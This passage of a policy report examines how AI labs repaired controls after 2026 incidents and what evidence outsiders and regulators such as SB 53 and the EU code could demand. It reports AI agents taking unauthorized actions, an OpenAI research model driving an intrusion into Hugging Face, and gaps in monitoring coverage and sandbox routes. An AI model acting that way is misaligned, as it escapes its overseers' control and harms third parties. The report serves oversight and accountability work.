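In their statements up to October, the labs do not report relaxing any of these repairs, and Anthropic's October decision made its rules stricter. This is weak evidence that the repairs have lasted, because most were less than three months old and companies are more likely to announce a new restriction than later exceptions to it.

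By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed internal and external cybersecurity evaluations and most reinforcement learning, but some high-risk training environments still needed manual review or a better monitor. OpenAI was slowly resuming some research and still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Ending a pause doesn't relax a control if the work meets conditions set in advance. But an outsider can't tell whether a pause ended because the repair was finished or because researchers were tired of waiting.

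Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the teams Anthropic moved to security work in April each had to meet exit conditions before returning. Most had done so by early summer. Some of Microsoft's early fixes did not last once staff had moved on, and it remains to be seen whether Anthropic's will. Useful evidence would be a named owner for each repair and a measurement taken after the original team left.

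### What an outsider could ask for

A regulator, customer or independent reviewer could learn a good deal from four kinds of evidence.

The first measure is the age of the lab's open exceptions. The lab should report how many are in force, grouped by how long ago someone first loosened the control, and count temporary exceptions separately from accepted risks and unknown cases. The count should cover instruction files and partners' environments as well as the lab's own permission system. Publishing the details would help attackers, so the lab could publish only the totals and give an auditor the full list.

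Next, the lab should report the share of exceptions that it renews when they come due, counting a new request for the same access as a renewal. This figure also helps check the exceptions' reported ages. If a lab grants exceptions for three months at a time and steadily renews 90% of them, only about 10% of those in force should be less than three months old. A lab that reports a 90% renewal rate and mostly young exceptions probably either has a new or fast-growing register or counts age from the latest renewal.

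A lab should report monitoring coverage as a percentage for each kind of use, including evaluations by partners. Phrases such as "most other forms" of internal use are too vague to compare across reports. The total used to calculate each percentage also needs to come from a source other than the monitoring system. Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of transcripts because the company did not know to include them. A lab could compare the number of transcripts its monitors received with the number of requests its models answered, since even an unmonitored test sends requests to a model.

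The most demanding request is for proof that a route is closed. The lab should show when it last tried to use the route, how it tried, and what happened. Someone outside the team that made the repair should run the test, and the lab should repeat it after every significant change.

The first two measures would have revealed little about the 2026 incidents. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, so neither could have listed it. AISI allowed internet access as standard practice and OpenAI provided its package service as a normal tool, so a register of exceptions might have left both out. A lab can also shrink its register by turning common exceptions into policy. Ages and renewal rates help find settings that somebody meant to close, but an outsider worried about agents escaping a test should prioritize monitoring coverage and proof of closure.

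Labs have shown that they can give outsiders this kind of access. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and the two can extend it. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, also investigated OpenAI's models and published their findings on the same day as the company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left some matters undisclosed. Both inquiries followed an incident, and the one into OpenAI's models focused on their behavior. Reviewers could use similar access to check settings and exceptions every year, before anything goes wrong.

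### What the disclosure rules require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is one of the few laws that address a lab's use of its own models. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use and from a model that circumvents oversight. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company.

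SB 53 requires the developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state's public-records law gives the public no right to see these summaries. A summary could satisfy SB 53 without including the number or age of open exceptions.

The law also requires reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. One category is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, which did not happen in the 2026 cases. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's incident qualifies, but an internet connection that stayed open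 for six months without a serious incident would not qualify.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks companies to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life. They must also give the AI Office a report on each model covered by the chapter. The report includes the versions they use internally and the model's role in developing or testing other models. For a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, the code calls for a first report within five days.

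The code ties the model report to the model's release on the European market. A company might therefore never have to file a report on a model it doesn't intend to release, even if agents running it had broad access inside the company for months. The model that drove most of the Hugging Face intrusion was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Neither set of rules directly requires the four kinds of evidence, but SB 53 gives outsiders some leverage. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. If a lab's framework said that every exception for an internal agent expires within 90 days, leaving one open longer could be a legal violation as well as a security problem. This also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep such specific limits out of the framework, so regulators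 may have to ask for them.
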